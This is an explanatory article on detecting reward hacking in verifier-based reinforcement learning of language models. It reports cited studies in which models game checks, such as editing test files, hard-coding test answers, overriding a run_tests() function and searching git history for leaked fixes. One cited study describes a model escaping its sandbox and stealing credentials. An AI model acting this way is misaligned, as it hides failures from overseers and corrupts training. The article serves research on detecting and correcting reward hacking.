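# Detecting reward hacking among rewarded attempts

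## What a reward does and does not say about an attempt

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns a high score on its training objective without doing what the objective's designers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

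Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, from the imperfect proxy that training optimizes. The proxy is hackable if some change in the system's behavior raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. They also proved that, across all possible stochastic policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. Their definition applies to a system's average behavior and does not label any single attempt as a hack.

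Anyone watching the boat could see the problem, and the score was also a clue, because no boat could reach it by completing the course normally. Language models that learn to write code or solve mathematics problems often train on a pass-or-fail check, which removes that clue because a program that cheats the check gets the same reward as a correct one.

### One task and its verifier

Suppose a model is given a small coding task in which it must write a function that takes a string and returns the length of its longest run of identical characters. The model can see three tests: "aabbbc" should give 3, "zzzzy" should give 4 and "abca" should give 1.

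The model writes a program. Each complete response is an *attempt*, or rollout, which in longer tasks can span many rounds of editing and testing. The model in training is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible response. A *verifier* runs the program on the three tests and returns a *reward* of 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise.

Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024). Standard training on human preferences uses a second neural network, called a reward model, to score each response. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied the same idea at scale, using a rule to compare mathematical answers with known solutions and running code against predefined test cases.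 The developers avoided reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies hack such models during large-scale training. However, a finite list of tests still leaves some inputs unchecked.

### Four groups of attempts

Four programs for the longest-run task show the basic cases.

| What the program does | Visible tests passed | Reward | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the current run and the longest run, comparing them at every character | 3 of 3 | 1 | Genuine success |
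| Looks the input up in a table of the three test strings and returns the stored answer | 3 of 3 | 1 | Rewarded exploit |
| Misreads the task and counts the most common character anywhere in the string | 2 of 3 | 0 | Honest failure |
| Stores answers for two of the test strings and returns 0 for everything else | 2 of 3 | 0 | Failed exploit |

The lookup table uses a *loophole*, a flaw in the task or verifier that lets an attempt earn reward without doing the intended work. Here the loophole is that the model can read every input the verifier will use to test the model's program. An attempt that uses a loophole is an *exploit*, whether or not it earns reward.

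The reward separates genuine successes and rewarded exploits from honest failures and failed exploits, but it does not separate genuine successes from rewarded exploits. Detection among rewarded attempts therefore means determining whether an attempt was an exploit, given that the verifier rewarded it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows formally that if the reward is always 0 or 1, the expected reward that training maximizes equals the probability that the verifier accepts a response, averaged over tasks. That probability is the chance of a correct accepted response plus the chance of a wrong accepted response. Shifting probability from the first to the second therefore leaves the training objective unchanged.

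A finer-grained reward does not necessarily help. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) examined a reward model that returns a continuous score. Its test set held 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. Genuine responses averaged 0.91 and exploits 0.89. Selecting only high-reward responses made similar averages inevitable, so these figures don't measure how often reward fails to separate the groups in general. But a detector working on rewarded attempts also has to tell apart responses with similarly high rewards. The text of the responses contained evidence that was missing from the rewards. When GPT-4 classified the same responses from their text alone, genuine responses averaged 0.78 and exploits 0.34.

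### Exploits and accepted errors

The four groups do not account for honest mistakes that the verifier misses. Suppose a fifth program goes through the string and, each time the character changes, compares the run that just ended with the longest so far. It never checks the final run. All three visible tests end in a run of length one, so the program passes, but given "abbb", it returns 1 instead of 3. The verifier therefore rewards an incorrect program that does not cheat.

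A sixth program begins with the lookup table of hard-coded test answers and uses a correct general routine for any other input. It answers every string correctly, but its reward came from the table.

A rewarded attempt can therefore be an *exploit*, an *accepted error*, or both. It is an exploit because of how it obtained the reward, and an accepted error because its result is wrong. The plain lookup table is both, the program that skips the final run is only an accepted error, and the table with a correct routine behind it is only an exploit.

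Real models produce all of these. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard competition problems in a folder with an editable test script and a file of visible test cases. It held out 30 percent of each problem's cases, up to ten, as hidden tests. No agent trained on the results, so "rewarded" here means passing the visible tests. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, two programs from OpenAI's Codex passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. One was a reward hack and the other a legitimate attempt. A failed hidden test is good evidence of an accepted error but much weaker evidence of an exploit. Across the agents, the legitimate programs with this result each failed only one hidden test, typically because they were too slow or missed an edge case.

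Google's Gemini CLI, by contrast, modified the test script before its last test run, which Gabor and colleagues count as reward hacking, but its solution was correct even under the original script. A working program can also contain hard-coded answers. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B at programming problems. Where the model could not edit the tests, they found 150 attempts that contained a shortcut, such as hard-coded outputs or special treatment of the visible inputs, and still passed a hidden suite of 12 cases. Some of these programs may still fail on other inputs.

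Failed exploits like the one in the table also occur in practice. When Anthropic's Claude Code hard-coded answers to unambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*, it covered only a small subset of the tests, and most of these programs failed the visible tests.

Studies use the word "hack" for different properties. Moya and colleagues apply it to every accepted error, honest or not, and their "hacked share" is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Jiang and colleagues label the shortcut itself and record separately whether it passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Among the example programs, the one that skips the final run is a hack by Moya and colleagues' definition, and the one with a lookup table and a correct routine is not. Labels based on behavior would count the lookup table program as a hack and not the one that skips the final run.

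Even a behavioral definition of reward hacking leaves some cases unclear. Some programs solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call these heuristic solutions and class them as undesirable but not reward hacking, since they may be a best effort at a problem the model could not solve. This choice affects the count considerably, because on unambiguous problems Claude Code hard-coded test cases in 2.1 percent of its attempts and wrote heuristic solutions in another 20.7 percent.

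### Why rewarded exploits matter most in training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, shows what happens to an exploit after the verifier accepts it. For each task the policy produces a group of attempts: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The verifier scores each one, and the algorithm converts the scores into *advantages*:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

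The update then makes attempts with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely, as *COPO* (2025) explains. When reward arrives only at the end, every token (word or word fragment) in an attempt receives the same advantage. The update therefore reinforces all of a rewarded exploit, including any written reasoning that led to it.

Suppose that, of ten attempts at the longest-run task, three are genuine successes, one is the lookup table and one is the honest program that skips the final run. The other five fail, including the half-finished lookup table. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each rewarded program gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. Training therefore reinforces the lookup table as much as a correct solution. It also already makes the half-finished lookup table less likely, though no one has detected it.

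Harder tasks make this worse. Suppose only two of the ten attempts pass, and both are lookup tables. The mean falls to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 0.4, so each exploit gets an advantage of +2 and each honest failure gets −0.5. If the policy cannot yet solve the task, the update then strengthens only cheating. *RePO* (2025) points out that GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero when all the rewards are equal. So if all ten attempts cheat successfully, the reward stops reinforcing cheating on that task but does not discourage it.

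What the policy learns this way may affect its behavior outside coding tasks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production training environments that they knew to be hackable, and the model learned to hack them. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, it also broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorized attack. In evaluations without a clear grader, the trained model appeared aligned. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for real incidents of this type. Comparing the trained model with the starting checkpoint shows what changed over the run, but cannot by itself separate the effect of the hacking from that of the other reinforcement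 learning.

### Detectors, thresholds and AUC

A *detector* takes an attempt and returns a score, with higher scores meaning that an exploit is more likely. It can be a fixed rule, a second language model that reads the attempt (an LLM judge) or a small classifier that reads the policy's internal states (a probe). Someone picks a *threshold*, and the detector flags every attempt that scores above it. *Recall* is the fraction of exploits that the detector flags. A *false alarm* is a flag on an attempt that is not an exploit, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of non-exploits that the detector flags. A *false reward*, by contrast, is the verifier's mistake of accepting a wrong attempt.

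Suppose a detector scores five rewarded attempts. The two exploits get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three genuine successes get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector catches one of the two exploits and flags no genuine successes. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both exploits but also flags one of the three genuine successes.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit scores higher than a randomly chosen non-exploit, with ties counting as one half. The five attempts form six such pairs. The exploit at 0.9 scores higher in all three of its pairs and the exploit at 0.4 in two, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A detector that used only the pass-or-fail reward as its score would give every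 rewarded attempt the same score, so its AUC on those attempts would be exactly 0.5. An AUC pooled over all attempts, including failures, measures something different and can be much higher.

In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) used these measures on a task where an agent's visible score could exceed its real progress because the agent either gamed the score or made honest mistakes. On 60 episodes, the main small monitor, built on a Llama model, reached an AUC of 0.64. Changing the small monitors' prompts only traded missed exploits for false alarms. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached 0.80 on the same inputs and flagged one of 35 honest failures. The sample contained only 14 exploits, so the 95 percent interval for the 0.80 is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93.

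AUC also does not account for how rare exploits are, which affects how much a flag can be trusted. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rewarded attempts are exploits, and a detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It flags 18 exploits and 49 other attempts, so its *precision*, the fraction of flags that are correct, is 27 percent.

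## How the share of exploits among rewarded attempts grows, and why reward cannot reveal it

How common exploits are among rewarded attempts depends on the verifier's error rate and on the difficulty of the task.

Let s be the true solve rate, the fraction of attempts at a task that are correct. Let f be the false-reward rate, the fraction of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts. If the verifier never rejects a correct attempt, a fraction s of all attempts earn reward by being correct, and a fraction f(1 − s) earn it despite being wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the hacked share q, the fraction of rewarded attempts that are wrong, honestly or not:

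q = f(1 − s) ÷ (f(1 − s) + s)

The complement, 1 − q, is the verifier's precision, which *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines as the proportion of accepted solutions that are correct.

If a verifier has f = 5 percent and a policy solves the task in half of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 500 correct attempts and on average 25 wrong ones, so q is about 5 percent. If the policy solves the task in only 5 percent of the attempts, the verifier accepts 50 correct attempts and on average 47.5 wrong ones, so q is about 49 percent. At a solve rate of 1 percent, q reaches 83 percent, even though f is still 5 percent.

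*Odds Law* (2026) states the same rule in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by a fixed factor, which is the verifier's acceptance rate for correct attempts divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Here the factor is 20, so even odds become 20 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 20 to 19.

The hacked share is higher if the verifier also rejects some correct attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula, which replaces s with the fraction of attempts that are both correct and accepted. If the verifier above rejected one correct attempt in ten, q at a 5 percent solve rate would rise from 49 to 51 percent. Iyengar also proves that when a system samples many attempts and submits one that the verifier accepted, its chance of being right levels off at the verifier's precision, so retrying does not solve the problem.

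An average over many tasks can hide large differences between them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, rewarding programs that passed the original tests (about three per problem). Zhang then ran the rewarded programs on a separate suite of about 105 tests per problem. On the 77 problems that a check before training had marked as leaky, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173 problems. These figures overstate the hacked share because the larger suite has defects of its own. Zhang examined all 2,821 failures and confirmed that about 48 percent were wrong code.

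### Why the false-reward rate changes during training

The value of f can change during training, because f is an average over the wrong attempts that the policy currently makes, and training changes which ones it makes. If f stayed at 5 percent, training would solve much of the problem by itself, since the hacked share of rewarded attempts would fall from 49 to 5 percent as the policy's solve rate rose from 5 to 50 percent.

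*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. The chance of a random error, such as a reward of 0 flipping to 1, depends only on whether the attempt is correct. The policy cannot learn to cause such errors, so f stays constant. A systematic error depends on some feature of the attempt, such as a keyword. The policy can learn to produce that feature, and f then rises.

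An experiment tested this on sums of several decimal numbers, where every answer could be checked exactly, by adding deliberate errors to an accurate verifier. One version of the verifier also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Its false-reward rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned reward, so the reward provided little to learn from and accuracy stalled. In Bayes' formula, f = 1 gives q = 1 − s, so the hacked share among rewarded attempts equals the error rate among all attempts, and acceptance carries no information about whether an answer is right.

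Another version accepted any response that contained the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy mostly added the word before sound arithmetic, but its accuracy leveled off.

The initial value of f did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It made fewer errors at the start than the verifier that accepted them on both sides, but training with it ended worse. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude from 58 studies of verifier errors that whether the policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

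The share of exploits does not always grow. In Zhang's experiment, 14.5 percent of rewarded programs failed the larger suite in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference within the noise. In two other model families, the share stayed flat or declined. The untrained models already made most of the same recurring mistakes, so the models seem to have earned reward for existing errors that the leaky tests missed, without learning new ones. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the main runs lasted 400 steps, so these results are weak evidence about larger models or longer training.

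Even there, in 11.9 percent of the GRPO groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the larger suite, so only suspect programs received positive advantage.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of exploitable errors as the largest gap in the field. Moya and colleagues supply part of that theory. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and replace GRPO's noisy steps with gradient flow, in which the policy's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

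Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q), and the probability of an accepted error is pq. Under gradient flow p never falls, but q can move either way. Correctness changes at the rate

(1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q)

The first term is the correctness gained as acceptance rises, and the second is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward errors. Reward rises while correctness falls exactly when the second term is larger.

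Suppose 60 percent of responses are rewarded and 30 percent of those are exploits, so 42 percent of all responses are correct. If training raises the rewarded share to 65 percent and the exploit share to 32 percent, the correct share rises to about 44 percent even though exploits make up more of the rewarded responses. If the rewarded share rises to 65 percent but the exploit share rises to 40 percent, the correct share falls to 39 percent. The reward curve is the same in both cases because it tracks only the share of responses rewarded.

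### What drives the hacked share

To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues divide responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. For each group they take the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of the group's total probability fastest. Call these directions g for correct responses, h for accepted errors and n for rejected responses. The log-odds of the hacked share, log(q ÷ (1 − q)), then change at the rate

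p(1 − p) × [ (h − g) · (g − n) + q‖h − g‖² ]

The hacked share grows whenever the bracket is positive.

The second term in the bracket is *hack bias*. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training pushes harder toward them as that share grows. This term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same.

The first term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. The direction g − n favors correct responses over rejected ones, and h − g favors accepted errors over correct responses. If the two point in broadly the same direction, whatever helps the policy produce correct responses instead of rejected ones helps it produce accepted errors even more. In the longest-run task, for example, a policy that learns to pay closer attention to the visible tests might get better at writing programs but improve even more at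 copying the expected answers. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it counteracts hack bias.

A simulation shows how leakage and hack bias work against each other. It had eight prompts with 48 possible responses each, few enough to compute every probability exactly. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, where q is the hacked share, so the initial tipping point was q = 25 percent. Reward rose whether q started at 10, 30 or 50 percent, but correctness rose throughout only from 10 percent. From 30 percent, correctness rose at first and then fell, and from 50 percent it fell from the beginning.

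The rejected responses also affected whether correctness rose or fell. Moya and colleagues kept the initial acceptance at two thirds and the hacked share at 30 percent, and changed only the features of the rejected responses, which changes the leakage. Correctness soon began to decline with leakage of +1, but improved throughout with leakage of −3. Two training runs can therefore begin with the same reward and the same hacked share, yet correctness can fall in one and rise in the other.

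The simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses, one from each group, each with its own adjustable score. The rate then reduces to (1 − p) × (probability of the accepted error − probability of the correct response), so the more common of the two accepted responses grows relative to the other. Hard tasks are risky because accepted errors can start out more common than correct responses. By Bayes' rule, with f = 5 percent, this happens once the solve rate falls below about 4.8 percent. A real language model shares its parameters across all responses, and Moya and colleagues do not claim that every neural policy behaves this way. The general formula gives the direction of change only for the current policy, and the directions g, h and n shift during training.

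### What the training record leaves undecided

Reward can rise in both good and bad runs, and the other quantities logged during training may not tell them apart either. Moya and colleagues consider a record of every prompt, response and reward, together with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step, but with no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. They prove three limits on what a method can guarantee from this record alone.

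- **Detection.** No monitor can reliably tell whether accepted errors exist at all.
- **Identification.** Even given that accepted errors exist, no monitor can guarantee the right label for any particular accepted response.
- **Selective control.** No adjustment to training can guarantee that accepted errors become less likely without making correct responses less likely.

The proofs all compare two ways of assigning correctness that fit the same verifier. Suppose the run-counting program is correct and the lookup table is wrong in one world, and the labels are swapped in the other. The verifier accepts both programs in both worlds. If training starts from the same policy and uses the same random choices in each world, the policy samples the same responses, the verifier returns the same rewards and the algorithm makes the same update. The next step therefore also starts identically, and by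 induction the two training records match throughout.

A monitor that reads only the record must label the lookup table the same way in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Random guessing does not help, because the monitor's error probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one is 50 percent or more. The same swap rules out selective control, because any update that makes the accepted errors less likely in one world makes the correct responses less likely in the other.

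For detection, the monitor must distinguish a world in which every accepted response is correct from one in which some are wrong. The records are again the same in both worlds, so the monitor raises an alarm equally often in each, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

These limits also apply to a common safeguard, a penalty on how far the policy drifts from a reference model. The penalty bounds how much the probability of accepted errors can change, but does not determine whether that probability rises or falls.

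Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues made an earlier form of this argument in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They imagined a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. As far as the robot can tell, either the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes could be corrupt. They proved that if there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, then for every true reward function an opposite one exists that produces the same observations. As a result, no agent can cut its worst-case loss to less than half that of the worst possible agent. They first explored richer data as a remedy, such as evidence about a state's reward that the agent can get without visiting that state.

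### How far the limits reach

These are worst-case results. They rule out a guarantee that holds for every assignment of correctness consistent with the verifier, including absurd assignments where the lookup table is right and the run-counting program is wrong. Anyone who has read the task description can reject that assignment, and running both programs on "abbb" shows which is correct. Moya and colleagues state that their results do not mean every monitor fails on every task.

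The results establish that a successful detector must use information from outside the record, which contains the responses but nothing that connects their content to correctness. An LLM judge supplies that connection from what it learned in its own training about the task, code and cheating, while hidden tests supply it directly.

A probe gets its outside information from the labeled examples it was trained on. The internal states it takes as input add nothing to the record, because anyone with the parameters and the responses can compute them. A clustering algorithm without labels might split rewarded attempts neatly into two groups, but someone would still have to look at examples to learn which group contained the errors.

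The assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct response is unrealistic, particularly in mathematics, where rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Dropping the assumption does not weaken the three limits, because it only adds possible assignments and keeps the pairs used in the proofs. It does complicate the remedy, because if the verifier rejects some correct responses, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer.

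The theory also deals with whether answers are correct, not how they were reached. Finding an exploit that still gives correct answers takes a different kind of outside information, a rule about which methods are legitimate.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues propose obtaining some of the missing information through *audits*. An audit reveals whether a particular accepted response is correct, which rules out every assignment that disagrees with the result.

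The simplest correction uses the audited errors to estimate which direction in parameter space makes accepted errors more likely, then moves the policy in the opposite direction. But correct responses depend on the same parameters, so this step can make them less likely too. *Projected audit correction* first removes the part of the step that would change the overall acceptance probability, p. The remaining step has no immediate effect on p, so any probability it takes from accepted errors must go to correct responses.

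The correction must still outweigh the verifier reward's push toward errors. The formal guarantee also assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy might produce and that their labels are right. Partial auditing can work if the audited errors point in roughly the same direction as the rest. If each accepted response has a one-in-four chance of an audit, every error found counts four times, which makes the estimate right on average but noisier.

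Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. The prompt also included a hint with the correct last two digits but at least one mistake in the first ten, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 responses in total, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table gives average results on test prompts.

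| Training | Accepted responses audited | Acceptance | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with projected correction | One quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
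| GRPO with unprojected correction | One quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Every trained condition ended with an acceptance rate within about a percentage point of 99 percent, so the reward alone would not have distinguished the run that was 2 percent correct from those above 95 percent. Under plain GRPO, the hacked share rose from 56.2 to 97.8 percent. The verifier's false-reward rate, calculated from the same figures, rose from 56 to 99 percent even though its rule never changed, because almost all of the policy's wrong answers were now copied hints.

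Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for full auditing. The projection mattered less than the audits, though it raised correctness sooner. After five rounds with full auditing, the projected version was 85.0 percent correct on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6 percent for the unprojected version. By the end, the unprojected version did about as well or slightly better.

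The setting favored both hacking and its correction. The model had already learned to copy hints and did so more often than it solved the task, a condition under which hack bias is strong. Nearly all the accepted errors were of one kind, every accepted response was equally likely to be audited, and the audit labels were exact. Finding every loophole would take more audits for a coding policy with many different ones, some of them rare. The theory also does not cover labels with systematic mistakes, such as those from a learned monitor that the policy might come to evade.

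Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with an accurate one at regular intervals. Using the accurate verifier on one step in ten turned most of the stalls into delays. With a keyword that caused accuracy to collapse, that rate did not prevent the collapse, and the accurate verifier was needed on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the feature that triggered the false reward and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

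## Loopholes in coding environments

The share of rewarded attempts that are hacks grows when the policy can find a flaw in the verifier and reproduce it, and coding environments contain many such flaws. In the longest-run task, the only loophole was that the model could read the tests. An agent that repairs real software has access to the project's code and tests, often its full history, and sometimes the internet. Any of these can let it earn the reward without repairing the software.

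Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, derived eight recurring flaw patterns from past incidents and built a system that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for them. For detection, it is more useful to group loopholes by which assumption behind the verifier is false, because each failed assumption leaves different evidence. The designers may have assumed that the tests are still the original ones, that the model's code cannot interfere with them, that a program computes its outputs instead of storing them, that the model worked out the solution itself, or that any program that passes is correct.

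### Test code that the model can change

In the simplest case, the test files sit in a folder that the model can write to. The verifier runs whatever files it finds there and gives the reward if they report success. A model can therefore earn the reward by changing an expected output or skipping a failing test.

Edits to test files are easy to detect, because anyone with a saved copy can compare the two versions. Gabor and colleagues used such edits as one of their three measures of hacking in *EvilGenie*. But an edit alone does not prove an exploit, because programmers routinely add tests when they fix a bug. Someone still has to check whether the edit made the tests easier to pass.

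Designers can close this loophole by restoring the original files before grading. Hamin and Edelman (2025) used a language model to search for cheating in the logs of past evaluations at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. One evaluation was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real past issues in open-source libraries. CAISI found that all five models it examined had edited test code on at least one of 498 tasks, but they gained nothing because the scoring system had restored the original tests. Such an attempt can still earn the reward if the rest of the patch works, so a rewarded attempt may contain an exploit that failed.

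### A test process that the model can influence

Protecting the test files is not enough if the tests run in the same process as the model's code. That code can replace a function that the tests call, change which library they load, or alter the result they report. The verifier then receives a passing result and rewards the attempt. In CAISI's logs, OpenAI's o3 tried to make the tests load a newer installed copy of the library it was supposed to repair, but this never worked.

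The evidence of this kind of exploit is in the submitted program, which contains code that affects how the tests run but does nothing for the task. A second check is to rerun the tests in a separate process that the program cannot reach, where an exploit that passed before should fail. Comparing test files does not help, because they have not changed.

### Visible cases that the model can memorize

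The lookup table from the longest-run task earned its reward this way. Such programs tend to contain the test values, or branches that apply only to particular inputs, and they usually fail on new inputs.

Stored values also occur in legitimate code. A date program may list the lengths of the months, and a recursive function needs fixed answers for its smallest cases. The detector has to determine whether the values belong to the problem or only to its tests, which requires understanding the task.

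### Answers left within reach

Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from real bugs that someone has already fixed. If the fix is still in the workspace or online, a model can copy it. The copied code passes because it is correct and the verifier checks only the final code.

Unlike most exploits, copied answers pass hidden tests as well as visible ones, so better testing cannot expose them, and the patch may look identical to an expert's work. The evidence is in the agent's actions, such as searching the project's history, downloading files, or opening a folder that the task gave it no reason to open.

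*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such case, in which an agent had to fix a bug in bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The researchers had deliberately left the project's full history in place. Before editing anything, the agent decided to look for the original fix. It searched the history once, using an issue number, and found a change identical to the official fix. The researchers' standard setup prevents this by replacing the history with a new one that contains only the faulty version.

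Removing an answer completely can be difficult because Git, which stores most projects' histories, keeps old versions even after the labels pointing to them are gone. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) therefore describes a procedure that physically deletes the fix and everything after it, then checks that nothing remains. The check stopped 12 runs before the agent started. A later audit still found five runs in which the agent had opened an older change to a file that the official fix also modified. The procedure had left those changes in place because they came before the fix, and removing them would have altered the task.

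Internet access creates the same problem. CAISI had allowed it on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software, and o3 used it on two tasks to read a newer version of the code it was fixing. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also describes an experiment in which Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, and the models' performance fell by about 15 percent. Some tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* leak the answer less directly, by letting an agent infer it from data stored near the task.

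Models search for answers even when none are available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen repository problems in an environment hardened so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it. They first searched the project's history for the official fix. Some then inspected Git's underlying storage directly, and later searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, and models differed in how often they searched and how far they escalated.

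These searches could not earn a reward, because the environment had no answer to leak. Gui's results therefore measure how readily models look for a shortcut, not the share of rewarded attempts that used one. Gui argues that the models learned the habit in training environments that did leak answers. That would fit with GRPO, which reinforces everything in a rewarded attempt, including the search that found the answer. Testing this explanation would require training the same model with and without the leaks, because a finished model's behavior cannot establish how the model acquired it.

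### Tests too weak to catch a wrong program

A verifier can be secure against all these exploits and still reward wrong programs because its tests check too little. Researchers in automatic program repair met this problem long before language models wrote patches. Early repair systems generated many small changes to a faulty program and kept any that passed its tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the reported successes of three such systems. The overwhelming majority of the patches were wrong, and most amounted to deleting part of the program. The paper also introduced Kali, a system that could only delete functionality, which produced at least as many correct patches as the earlier ones. These systems had no notion of cheating and searched for any change that passed the tests,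 and removing a feature was often the easiest one to find.

The same thing happens with modern agents. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied passing patches from three tools on SWE-bench Verified. About 8 percent of them failed other tests that the projects' developers had written but the benchmark did not run. Nearly 30 percent behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input, which is not always a mistake. On manual inspection, the researchers judged a little over a quarter of these differing patches to be certainly wrong. Because all the patches studied had passed, the results directly estimate accepted errors among rewarded attempts, but they do not separate exploits from honest mistakes.

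CAISI looked for the more blatant cases, in which a patch passed the tests but clearly would not work in the real project. It found five among o4-mini's 498 attempts and none among the other four models' attempts. In one, a check in the code failed when some of its data overlapped. The issue description suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check.

A weak test can also reward an agent for reaching the right outcome by the wrong means. On CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability, and some tasks count the attack as successful if the server stops responding. Several models overwhelmed the server with traffic instead. Their submissions didn't have to contain anything false, since the server did go down. CAISI counts this as cheating regardless of what the model understood about the rules, because the result no longer measures what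 the evaluators intended.

Weak tests leave the least evidence. An honest but wrong patch can pass them without any suspicious search, file edit or stored answer. The error shows only in how the patch behaves on other inputs, so detecting it requires stricter tests or a reader who understands the program.

### One environment in detail

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built an environment with a single loophole, which a model discovered during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming interviews. They kept only problems the model did not already solve every time and trained it on 992 of them, where its success rate started at 20 percent. The model answered without written reasoning, so a detector that reads its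 output can use only the final response.

A response earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes all the tests. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but not that the model can define a function with the same name. If it does, its version replaces the real one, and the real tests never run.

Wong and colleagues also ran the real tests separately, which let them sort every response into one of five categories. The rewards in the table are for code that compiles.

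| Category | Replaces the test function | Passes the tests that run | Passes the real tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Correct, with attempted hack | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Reward hack | Yes | Yes | No | 3.5 |
| Attempted hack | Yes | No | – | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | No | No | No | 0.5 |

A response counts as a reward hack only if it replaces the test function and fails the real tests, so a correct program that replaces the function does not count, even though it uses the loophole.

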